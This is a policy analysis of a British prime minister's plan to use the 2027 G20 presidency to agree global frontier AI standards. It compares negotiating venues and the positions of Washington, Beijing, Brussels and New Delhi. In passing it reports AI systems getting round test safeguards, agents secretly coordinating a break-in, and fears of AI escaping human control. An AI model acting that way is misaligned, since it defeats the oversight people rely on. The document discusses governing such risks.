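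The last argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that safety standards and the science of AI risk are at an early stage, and that people disagree about whether to create a frontier regulator soon or leave it to a later bill. According to eWeek, for example, a testing law would have to specify whether it covered the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection. If Britain settled on one definition in 2026 and the G20 chose another in 2027, companies would have to satisfy both or Parliament would have to amend the law.

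That is a reason to keep technical details out of an Act, but only a weak reason not to pass one. Parliament could create the basic powers to demand models, receive incident reports and halt releases, and let ministers update the definitions through regulations. The business committee also wants more flexible rules, and the Tony Blair Institute mentions giving ministers interim powers while the science develops. A power to examine models would probably not clash with an international agreement meant to increase transparency.

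The Tony Blair Institute also asked the government for a clear timeline for any later bill. Officials could not give MPs one in October. If ministers wait for the G20 summit in the autumn of 2027, they will have less than two years to pass a law before the next general election is due.

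## Why the G20, and what it can deliver

Waiting for the G20 makes sense only if it can produce something worthwhile, and its formal powers are limited. Burnham discussed his plans in an interview with The Economist in early November. According to a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Economist назвал главную тему саммита G20* (2026), developing global AI standards would be the main task of the 2027 summit, and Britain hoped to use the AI Security Institute's work to act as an intermediary between the United States and China. Burnham admitted that it would be hard to create a framework both countries could accept.

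Starmer had planned to make growth and global stability the main themes of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to The London Weekly. Burnham has moved AI to the top of the agenda, though it will not be the only topic. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' essays from Global Governance Media, includes his essay "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda".

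### From a priority to a declaration

The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so the government chairing it picks the priorities, sets up working groups, runs the meetings and usually circulates the first drafts. Finance ministries and central banks negotiate in one track. The leaders' personal representatives, or sherpas, run the other, which covers nearly everything else and would include AI. Ministers meet during the year to settle what their officials could not, and the sherpas combine the results into a declaration. At the summit, leaders approve agreements that governments have negotiated throughout the year, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Leaders’ Summit 2025*. They rarely add much at that stage, so Burnham needs most of his text agreed by early autumn.

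| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August to 2 September 2026 | Finance ministers, then innovation ministers, meet in North Carolina |
| 30 and 31 October 2026 | Foreign ministers meet in Atlanta |
| 14 and 15 December 2026 | Leaders' summit in Miami |
| Later in December 2026 | Britain takes over from the United States |
| During 2027 | Officials and ministers meet under British chairmanship |
| 27 and 28 November 2027 | Leaders' summit in Manchester |
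| 2028 | South Korea holds the presidency |

News On AIR (2026), India's public broadcaster, gives the Atlanta dates, and the G20 Research Group's *G20 Summits*, a list kept at the University of Toronto, gives the Miami dates. The exact Manchester dates are less certain, because they come from ПРАЙМ's account of the interview and the Toronto list has only "United Kingdom, 2027". The city and month are better supported. On his first day in office, Burnham told Trump that the summit would be in Manchester, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Media outlets have reported on the venue for the 2027 G20 summit* (2026), and Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, also expects it in November.

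A G20 presidency normally begins on 1 December, as the American one did in 2025, but the Miami summit falls so late that Britain will take over after it. That leaves Burnham about eleven months.

He also can't control what happens afterwards. Each new chair can drop its predecessor's work, and the Americans have just done so. Emerging economies had held the presidency for four years and built up their own agenda. Carnegie Endowment's *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (2025) predicted that Washington would change it dramatically. By July 2026, diplomatic sources were describing a hollowed-out agenda and a summit that served as a backdrop for Trump to meet Xi Jinping, as Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported. Anything Burnham starts that takes longer than a year will depend on South Korea, a fairly promising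 successor because it co-hosted the 2024 AI summit with Britain.

### How members block or weaken a text

The G20 works by consensus, meaning that no government objects, so a single government can hold up a text over something unrelated to AI. Negotiators had this kind of trouble with the Miami declaration. On 7 November Russia's deputy foreign minister said that work on it was well under way and that the text centred on economic problems (Карпенко, 2026, *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США*). In early December a Russian ambassador was still describing disagreements over some sections (РИА Новости, 2026, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*). *Заключить контакт* (Базанов and Костина, 2026) traced the dispute to American demands to rewrite world trade rules in a way that would legitimise Trump's tariffs. These accounts are all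 Russian, and Moscow has an interest in presenting the Americans as the obstacle. But a similar quarrel in November 2027 could delay the Manchester declaration even if every member liked the paragraphs on AI.

When a government won't agree to a text, the chair can publish it in the chair's own name. The finance ministers' meeting in Asheville ended with a G20 chair's statement (2026), and a footnote records that China objected to four paragraphs, which dealt with the world economy, trade imbalances and debt relief. China did not object to the passages on AI, including one that welcomed AI investment while recognising risks to the financial sector. That is mildly encouraging for Burnham, although the AI passages did not call for any action.

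The United States boycotted the Johannesburg G20 summit in November 2025, and the leaders who came adopted a declaration anyway. *The US G20 Presidency*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs, takes this as proof that an absent member has no veto. That won't help Burnham much, because a frontier AI agreement without the United States would leave out the government best placed to enforce it against most of the leading developers.

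Attendance is a problem. None of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin went to Johannesburg, and the three last attended a G20 summit together in 2019, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?* (2026). The council hopes Britain's presidency will restore some continuity, and warns that excluding South Africa from the 2026 meetings could set a damaging precedent.

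### What ministers agreed in North Carolina

The most awkward precedent for Burnham came 20 days before his speech. On 2 September, innovation ministers meeting in Chapel Hill agreed the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that "all 20 countries" had agreed to the accompanying statement, according to IANS (2026). The British government published the statement two days later as an agreed text.

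The ministers called on members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while taking part in international discussions. They wanted governments to rely on existing rules for each industry where possible, to save new regulation for problems those rules can't handle, and to consider what a country loses by adopting a technology late. In their joint statement, they affirmed that consumers would decide, through free-market competition, which AI models best met their needs. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reported that they had told countries to refrain from rules that would hinder innovation. The ministers' own wording is gentler, but it also discourages new regulation.

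Burnham's call for a single set of global standards is quite hard to reconcile with the position a British delegation had accepted three weeks earlier, that each country should make its own policy.

British negotiators can still use some of the ministers' wording. The ministers left room for new rules on novel problems, and hundreds of agents secretly coordinating a break-in should qualify. They also supported "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards", including international ones. A requirement that a company be able to halt its agents within a set number of minutes would fit that description well. But the section of their statement on AI standards is mostly about making trade easier, and American negotiators can point to the sentence on sovereignty.

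The Miami declaration will be an early sign of how much room there is. If leaders copy the sovereignty language into it, Burnham will start his presidency by asking them to qualify something they signed days earlier.

### Gordon Brown's summit

Burnham looks to a more encouraging precedent in Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20. He hopes to use the same model for AI, according to a Politico analysis reported by the Greek news site Enikos (2026) in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Brown's London summit took place on 1 and 2 April 2009, less than five months after G20 leaders first met, in Washington. The leaders in London pledged more than $1 trillion to stabilise the world economy and created the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for dangers in the financial system and coordinate the rules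 against them.

The FSB can't order a government to do anything, and no treaty obliges countries to follow its standards. Even so, many of the standards from that period became law. One example is the standards for bank capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything.

1. The Basel Committee, an older group of central banks and bank supervisors, wrote new rules in 2010, known as Basel III. They raised the minimum level of the best-quality capital from 2% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, to 4.5%, with a further 2.5% as a cushion.
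2. G20 leaders endorsed the rules and promised to apply them.
3. Each country put them into its own law or regulations, and its supervisors enforced them with powers they mostly had already.
4. The Basel Committee and the FSB checked which countries had done so and published the results.

A government that fell behind faced awkward questions from investors and other regulators, and its banks risked being less welcome abroad. This pressure was weaker than a court's, but it worked reasonably well because banks depend on other countries' trust.

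Brown had several advantages that Burnham lacks. The financial crisis had already happened, so he did not have to persuade anyone that one was possible. He could also build on existing organisations. The FSB replaced a forum that the G7 had set up in 1999, and the Basel Committee dated from the 1970s. Nearly every member had a regulator that could inspect and punish banks. The Americans wanted stronger rules after the crisis began in their own housing market, and China and other emerging economies gained seats on bodies that rich countries had kept for themselves.

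Most G20 governments, including Britain's, have no agency that could carry out the third step for frontier AI. Burnham has put off the legislation that could create one in Britain.

Burnham has the advantage that only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas thousands of banks had to change their behaviour after 2009. If the United States and China each enforced a standard at home, that would achieve most of what a global standard is meant to achieve, whatever the other members did.

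The timing is less favourable. The Basel Committee finished the last parts of Basel III in December 2017, and finance ministers in Asheville were still exchanging updates on implementing them almost nine years later. Open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by only months. An AI standard that took that long would apply to systems nobody used any more. To avoid this, governments would need to base the standard on lasting duties, such as reporting incidents, and leave the technical limits to a body that could revise them quickly.

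The FSB has also begun work on AI, and finance ministers said in Asheville that they were looking forward to its finished paper on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. But the paper is for financial firms that use AI, and the FSB has no role in supervising the companies that build it.

### The principles of 2019

The G20 has agreed principles for AI once before. In May 2019 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted a set that covered both governments and the people who develop and run AI systems. Japan held the G20 presidency that year and took the text to its ministers in June. Leaders then welcomed the principles in Osaka and described them as non-binding. There were five:

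- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect human rights and fairness, with safeguards that allow for human decisions.
- People should be able to understand and challenge its results.
- It should be secure and safe throughout its life.
- The organisations behind it should be accountable.

The G20's main contribution at Osaka was to extend the text to governments that had played no part in adopting it, including China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which don't belong to the OECD. That gave later negotiators a common vocabulary. The OECD began to catalogue national AI policies against the principles, and its definition of an AI system, revised in 2023, strongly influenced the one in the EU's AI Act. Both developments came more from the OECD's continued work than from the G20's endorsement.

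It is hard to find a developer that changed what it did because of the Osaka principles. The G20 set no deadlines and asked nobody to check compliance. Since then its members have mostly just cited the principles. The G20's task force on AI listed them among earlier commitments in 2025, and the ministers in Chapel Hill acknowledged them in a single sentence.

Agreeing the Manchester Compact's four guardrails would be less of a breakthrough than it might seem, because Washington and Beijing accepted safety, transparency and some room for human decisions seven years ago. The Compact is more explicit about control, and it adds prompt incident reporting and outside verification. Burnham has to protect those additions in the negotiations. Other governments will find them the easiest to soften, because they are the parts that could burden companies.

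### The other places to negotiate

Burnham could have taken his plan elsewhere, and each of the alternatives does something the G20 can't.

| Venue | Members | What it can produce | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Declarations by consensus, with no enforcement | Both are members |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 UN members; 40 experts on the panel | Discussion and scientific reports | Both are UN members |
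| AI summit series | Whoever the host invites; 87 countries in New Delhi's declaration | Voluntary declarations and company promises | Both signed at Bletchley Park and New Delhi |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU taking part | Declarations and voluntary codes for companies | The United States is a member; China is not |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including Britain and the EU | Shared methods for testing models | The United States was a founder; China was not |

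The UN has by far the best claim to speak for everyone. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026 with nearly 4,000 participants. Its new scientific panel, whose members serve independently of governments and companies, presented its first report there. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, which is close to what Burnham proposed about eleven weeks later. But the Estonian co-chair told delegates that the aim was to understand their differences better, not to eliminate them. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI and will meet again in New York in 2027, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening session.

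That meeting could help Burnham. Most countries have no seat of their own in the G20, including Norway, whose initiative he praised in his speech. If he wants global standards, he will have to take them to a body where the other governments can comment.

The G7 is easier to manage. In 2023 its members agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process, and companies have since published reports on how they follow it. But China isn't a member, and the United States takes over the chair in 2027, so it will be able to promote its own approach to AI there while Britain promotes the Compact at the G20.

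The AI summits have produced more on frontier AI than the G20 has, including the promises companies made in Seoul. But each host changes the focus, which shifted from safety at Bletchley Park to development in New Delhi. Staff in the network of institutes know how to test a model but can't commit their governments to anything.

The G20 is the smallest of these groups to which both the United States and China permanently belong, and its leaders meet every year, which makes it a good place to seek a political agreement. But it is a poor place to write a technical standard, because sherpas negotiate about everything from debt to climate and few of them know how to measure whether an AI monitor works. The sensible approach, as in 2009, would be for leaders to agree on what they want and have a specialist body write the standards and check who complies. The network of institutes is the obvious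 candidate, but China would have little reason to accept standards from a body it doesn't belong to. The Basel Committee dealt with a similar problem in 2009 by inviting China to join.

### What success or failure would look like

A strong result in Manchester would be a declaration, agreed by both the United States and China, with at least one duty that an outsider could check. Incident reporting is the best candidate. Leaders would define a serious incident to include near misses and internal tests, and set a deadline for reports and a date by which each government would make the duty binding at home. They would also give a standing body the staff to revise the technical details and publish reviews of each country's progress, and South Korea would agree to continue the work in 2028. None of this needs a treaty, but it would be a lot to achieve in eleven months, and nothing the G20 agreed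 on AI in 2026 suggests that it is likely.

A weak result is much easier to imagine. Leaders would welcome the four guardrails in a paragraph or two, add that countries should apply them according to "national circumstances", and ask officials to keep talking. Burnham could announce that the world had agreed on human control of AI, even though no company would have to do anything new. That would still fulfil his promise to "work towards" common standards. The statement might be useful if it came with a working group and a date for its first draft. Without those, it would probably have as little effect as the 2019 principles.

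The effort could fail in several ways. One large member might reject the AI section, leaving Britain to publish it as a chair's statement. A dispute over tariffs or a war might block the whole declaration. Or leaders might sign a text that repeats the Carolina language on sovereignty but omits the Compact.

Burnham would then have to decide whether to go ahead with just the countries that agreed with him. The headline on Enikos's report describes his plan as a "coalition of the willing". If Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU adopted the same incident reporting rules and applied them to every company selling in their markets, American developers would have to comply or lose many customers. Burnham would not have achieved his "single set" of global standards, but those countries would learn more about dangerous models than they would from a unanimous but non-binding statement.

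## Britain as broker between Washington, Beijing and Brussels

Burnham wants the United States and China to accept the same standards, and would go ahead without some of the G20's members only as a fallback. He thinks Britain is well placed to bring the two countries together. Hits Radio and Stanciuc both report that he wants Britain to act as an "honest broker".

An honest broker helps others reach a deal without secretly favouring any side. Otto von Bismarck claimed that role in 1878, before he hosted the Congress of Berlin, but many Russians came away believing he had cheated them. Burnham's claim to the same role for Britain depends on the other governments trusting Britain, needing its expertise and wanting a deal.

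He gave the General Assembly his grounds in a few short sentences.

| Burnham's ground | What it gives Britain | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| "America's closest ally" | A hearing from the government that hosts most of the leading developers | China may count Britain as part of the American side |
| "Deep ties" with the EU | Good relations with the largest market that has binding rules on frontier AI | Britain lost its vote on EU law when it left |
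| Work with China, India and Brazil | Contacts outside the Western alliances | Contact is a long way from influence |
| The Security Council | A permanent seat beside the United States, China, Russia and France | The others don't need Britain in order to meet |
| The Commonwealth | Links with 56 countries, including India, Canada and South Africa | It has no common policy on AI |
| The CPTPP | Trade rules shared with Japan, Canada, Australia and others | Neither the United States nor China belongs |

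These grounds are good evidence that Britain can get a meeting with almost anyone. But France could cite similar ones, with a vote in the EU instead of Commonwealth membership, and none of them relates to AI.

### Whether the others trust Britain

Washington trusts Britain up to a point. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute, but by mid-October Britain had regained access through talks. The dispute over tax has lasted longer. The technology deal the two governments announced in 2025 included £31 billion of promised investment from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the deal had only partly revived by late October 2026. The two sides still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, and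 the Americans were threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

The same deal could cause Burnham trouble in Beijing. Its informal memorandum of understanding provides for Britain and the United States to align their AI policies and develop AI standards together. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether the draft standards Britain brings to the G20 are neutral or Anglo-American.

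Beijing has already questioned Britain's good faith. On 4 November reporters asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, about a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that China was "highly likely" to make frequent use of AI for hacking by 2028. Mao replied that Britain was politicising cybersecurity to suppress Chinese AI, and that this would "damage the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). The Global Times is state-run and some of this is routine diplomatic indignation, but Mao linked the dispute to AI safety, where Burnham wants China's help. Britain can hardly stop publishing threat assessments to secure that help.

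The complaint also undermines one of the more practical ideas for a British role. In March Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommended diplomatic back-channels and expert networks for AI emergencies, similar to the Cold War "red phones". If a swarm of agents attacked a power grid, for example, specialists who already knew each other could quickly work out whether a government was behind it. The paper gave the National Cyber Security Centre as an example of an established body in this field, but by November Beijing was complaining about the centre.

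Carter reported that Burnham presented Britain as a possible bridge between countries in a speech that also attacked Moscow. Burnham had good reason to be harsh, but Russia is a G20 member, and any member can delay the Manchester declaration.

Britain's best evidence that it can bring the United States and China together is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both signed. But the declaration required almost nothing of either country, and Joe Biden was president at the time. Since then Britain has joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, which China signed. Chairing the G20 in 2027 won't help Britain look neutral either, because the chair normally works with the previous and next chairs, which will be the United States and South Korea, another American ally.

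### Who needs British expertise

The second premise is much stronger. The AI Security Institute is among the best public bodies in the world at testing frontier models, and Cavanaugh and Singer add that a British industry employing more than 12,500 people to check AI systems has grown up around it. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said on 30 November that he was opening the institute's capabilities to other countries. Officials in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia have few other places to ask whether an American model could help someone build a weapon.

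American secrecy makes the offer more attractive. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The American counterpart to the British institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that the center's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office as well. Other governments may reasonably want a second opinion on tests that a president's staff can influence.

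The countries that most need British help have the least power over AI companies. The United States has its own testers and hosts most of the developers. China has its own safety framework, and no Chinese company is on the list of those giving the institute early access. The institute also learned much of what it knows through confidential access to unreleased American models. It can teach other countries how to run tests, but if it shared its findings about a particular model, it might lose access to future ones.

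### Washington since September

Hours before Burnham spoke, according to Hits Radio, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. He said the technology would now officially be called super intelligence, and promised to encourage it and not "rein it in", though he also said the Justice Department would watch it closely. Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi Jinping.

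Trump's position then shifted slightly. On 29 September he announced the accord with AI companies that provides for internal and external reviews of their technology, which Scripps News covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" which needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

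Trump's view on whether AI needs oversight has changed more than his view on whether other countries should have a say in it. His November remark about regulation is probably the better guide to what Burnham will hear in private, because Trump was talking to other leaders. The White House does not appear to have replied publicly to the Manchester Compact.

American interests point the same way. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* observes that a country with most of the leading developers gains less from international oversight than countries with none. The principles that G20 ministers accepted in North Carolina in September also favour regulating demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face would count as a demonstrated harm, but Burnham's biggest worry,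 AI that improves itself beyond human control, might not. The ministers also agreed their own *AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which opens with productivity, factories and small businesses.

Burnham has one opening with Trump, who objects to guardrails because China might get ahead. An agreement that also restrained Chinese companies would partly answer that objection. But Trump would need to believe that China was complying, so the agreement would still need outside checks.

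### What China wants

In public, China sounds closer to Burnham than the United States does. On 15 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and said no country or company could solve the problem alone. His remarks were compatible with the Compact's control guardrail. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Chinese authorities had published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with an updated classification of risks and recommendations for dealing with them.

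He was answering a question about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down. The research firm Omdia thinks China sees such calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*. Trump worries that restraint would help China, and Beijing apparently worries that it would help America. A trusted third party could be very useful if both sides let it check on them.

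But China can take its ideas elsewhere. It wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, and Mao repeated this in November when complaining about Britain. China has also built its own organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in China, according to Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). That article is plainly hostile to Beijing, but it is right that two rival groups are forming. In August, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about an American plan to tell members of a US-led AI partnership that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". A spokesperson answered that countries could choose their own partners, according to People's Daily's *China opposes camp-based confrontation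 on AI* (2026).

The two powers are also talking directly. By 28 September they had set up a China-US AI Dialogue, which Guo called an "important pathway" for developing AI for good around the world, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). It includes an emergency channel for reporting incidents, the subject of an online discussion in November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment thought the leaders' summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" because the leaders chose ceremony over action.

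Neither Washington nor Beijing needs Burnham to pass on messages, but he can offer them a text that also includes the other large economies, which a bilateral dialogue can't produce. In return, China would probably want a UN role in the follow-up, its own experts among the specialists who write the standards, and no special limits on the open-weight models its companies give away. Britain would find the last of these hardest to concede.

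### What Brussels and New Delhi want

The EU already has binding rules for frontier AI, so it would want common standards that fit them. Ideally a company could run one set of tests and file one incident report for Brussels, London and Washington. The danger for Brussels is a weak global text that companies could cite as a reason to loosen the AI Act. This is plausible because the EU endorsed the North Carolina principles, which Forkast, a news site, described as a deliberate counterweight to European regulation.

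Europeans don't always agree among themselves either. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing power for AI, after France at first opposed it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites this as an example of how Japan, South Korea and the EU still join American schemes when they have no framework of their own, even though they distrust Washington more than they used to. Britain also belongs to Pax Silica.

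India would probably ask first for access to AI. Its November 2025 AI guidelines rely mostly on existing laws, and the summit it hosted in February focused on spreading AI's benefits. This view is common in the G20 outside the richest countries. G20 leaders meeting in Johannesburg in 2025 treated AI mainly as a tool for inclusive development, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. India also works with the richest countries, and took part in this year's G7 as a partner country, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

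India has a particular reason to read Burnham's fourth guardrail carefully. He told MPs that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", and earlier this year the US government cut off everyone outside America from Anthropic's Fable. An Indian company that lost the model overnight will want to know who decides which actors are good. India might readily accept safety duties if governments promised not to use them as a pretext for withholding the technology.

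### Where the positions overlap

Some observers think the gap is smaller than the speeches suggest. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, lists frontier risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance in the EU and India. It also cites Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who said in May that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The article was promoting a forthcoming report that calls for a global compact, so it emphasises the areas of agreement. That agreement covers some of the Compact's guardrails but not others.

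| Guardrail | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Companies write their own minimum controls | Wants safeguards against losing control | Developers must assess and reduce the risk |
| Incident reporting | Wants immediate disclosure to its own task force | Has an emergency channel with Washington | Deadlines start at two days |
| Outside checks | Auditors that the companies hire | Unlikely to let foreign experts into its labs | The Commission can test models itself |
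| Keeping AI from bad actors | Has proposed a protocol with China | Would be the other party to it | Developers must reduce the risk of misuse |

Britain could help make incident reporting systems compatible, since Washington, Beijing and Brussels each have one or are building one. Neither this nor keeping dangerous models from terrorists would require any of them to give up much in principle. Outside checks are harder to agree on, but without them Washington and Beijing could not find out whether the other was keeping its promises, and would remain as suspicious of each other as they are now.

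### Politico's assessment in December

Politico examined the plan in early December and concluded, according to Enikos, that Burnham has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions, turbulence in his own government and warnings from technology companies. His first job at the G20 will be to win agreement on technical standards for frontier AI, starting from the Compact's guardrails.

The doubts inside government are partly about Burnham himself. He admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and marvelled at how much more serious the issue had become in his four months in office. Some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp. This is gossip, but it fits Manthorpe's finding in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, from before Burnham took office, that his team didn't regard AI as a priority in itself. Burnham could still negotiate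 well despite coming to the issue late, but foreign governments will care more about whether his ministers agree on what they want. In October, officials could not tell MPs when or how the government would act at home.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies Burnham has been consulting, are awkward allies. At a G7 meeting this year they called for a coalition led by the United States, and Canada agreed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Britain would be a junior member of that coalition, and China would be outside it.

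Politico also describes Burnham's plan as a way to unite rich countries around common standards in a "coalition of the willing". This differs from brokering because the organiser of a coalition picks a side and recruits for it. China could fairly regard a club of rich American allies as one of the camps it says it opposes. Chatham House has encouraged both roles. Its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) urged Britain to help middle powers cooperate, and its *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) said Britain could lead on guardrails but needed the United States and China on board.

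The two can be combined if Burnham gets the order right. A coalition ready to act would give Washington and Beijing a reason to negotiate, since both would want some influence over rules their companies might have to follow anyway. They can dismiss it as a bloc if he announces it too early, but if he waits until the G20 talks have failed, he may have only weeks left as chair.

### Can a dependent country be neutral?

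The most damaging objection to Britain as a broker is that it relies on the United States for its security and for nearly all of its frontier AI, except what Google DeepMind builds in London for an American parent. The loss of Fable caused what Manthorpe calls a "major panic" among people who think about AI outside America. In the same speech that offered Britain as a go-between, Burnham announced that he was negotiating a defence partnership on AI with the United States. He also stayed out of the Norwegian and Finnish declaration.

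Burnham's supporters can reply that mediators are often close to one side, and that this can be why the other side wants them. The United States was arming Israel when it brokered the Camp David Accords in 1978, and Egypt accepted it as mediator largely because Washington could put pressure on the Israelis. On this view, Beijing needs Britain to be able to win concessions from the White House that China can't get by asking, and doesn't need it to be neutral.

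The comparison is a good one, and it shows how little leverage Britain has. Israel depended on American help, whereas here the broker depends on its ally. Britain can persuade the Americans, as it did over model testing in October, but it has little to threaten them with. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* proposes to fix this by making Britain's continued access to AI valuable to Washington and the labs, and by preparing the country to cope if it lost that access. This is sensible, but it will take several years, and the Manchester summit is less than twelve months away.

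In the meantime, Britain can show that it is fair, even if it isn't neutral. The AI Security Institute has published unflattering results about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and about its own mistakes, while depending on those companies for access. If it tested American and Chinese models by the same published methods, Beijing would have some reason to trust its findings. Burnham could also ask India or Brazil to help draft the Compact, so that China would not see it as a British text edited by the United States.

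Another approach, suggested by the former minister Darren Jones, is for Britain to sign the Norwegian and Finnish proposal first and then offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply it. Britain's best example so far of holding out against the Americans is a tax. Signing first would lose it some goodwill in Washington, but would show other governments that it can take a position on AI before it knows whether the Americans approve.

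## The Norwegian-Finnish declaration Britain did not sign

The declaration that Jones wanted Britain to sign is less than a page long and has no legal force. It came out of phone calls that Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, made to other leaders in mid-September, after Hubinger's warning. Støre told a reporter that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

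Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the declaration on 21 September, the day before Burnham's speech. The Finnish presidency's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), quotes Stubb as saying that countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that they should cooperate. Støre wanted the most advanced models developed only as fast as people could keep control of them. The declaration warns about the pace of development but doesn't call for a slowdown.

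### What the signatories asked for

The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders begin with AI's power and its potential to improve lives. They then warn of serious risks, and mention recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and breaking into real systems. Their main principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and they make three requests:

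1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
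3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The declaration asks for "mandatory" tests, but the leaders addressed that request to companies, and none of them committed to passing a law requiring the tests. A company that ignores the declaration faces no penalty. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language article, also points out that the declaration creates no binding rules.

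Leaders or ministers from 20 countries had signed the declaration by its launch, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada and Micheál Martin of Ireland, as well as signatories from Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government's version the next day listed 21 countries, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. France joined on 23 September, and two days later Perspektif counted 26.

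Von der Leyen's signature did not commit every EU member, and Italy and Poland had not signed by 22 September. Neither had the United States, China, Britain, Japan or India. The signatories therefore represented many of AI's users but few of its leading developers. Britain would have added the headquarters of Google DeepMind and one of the world's best public testing bodies.

### How it compares with Burnham's plans

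The declaration overlaps heavily with what Burnham said in New York and with the Manchester Compact he proposed in November.

| Subject | The declaration | Burnham's speech | The Compact's guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Human direction, oversight and control" | "Fundamental decisions" for elected governments | People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in |
| Testing before release | Mandatory, under company protocols | No specific demand | No specific demand |
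| Outside checks | Independent evaluators with sufficient access | "Transparency and access" to help governments prepare | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | No specific demand | Developers report them quickly |
| Misuse | No specific demand | No specific demand | Models kept from bad actors |
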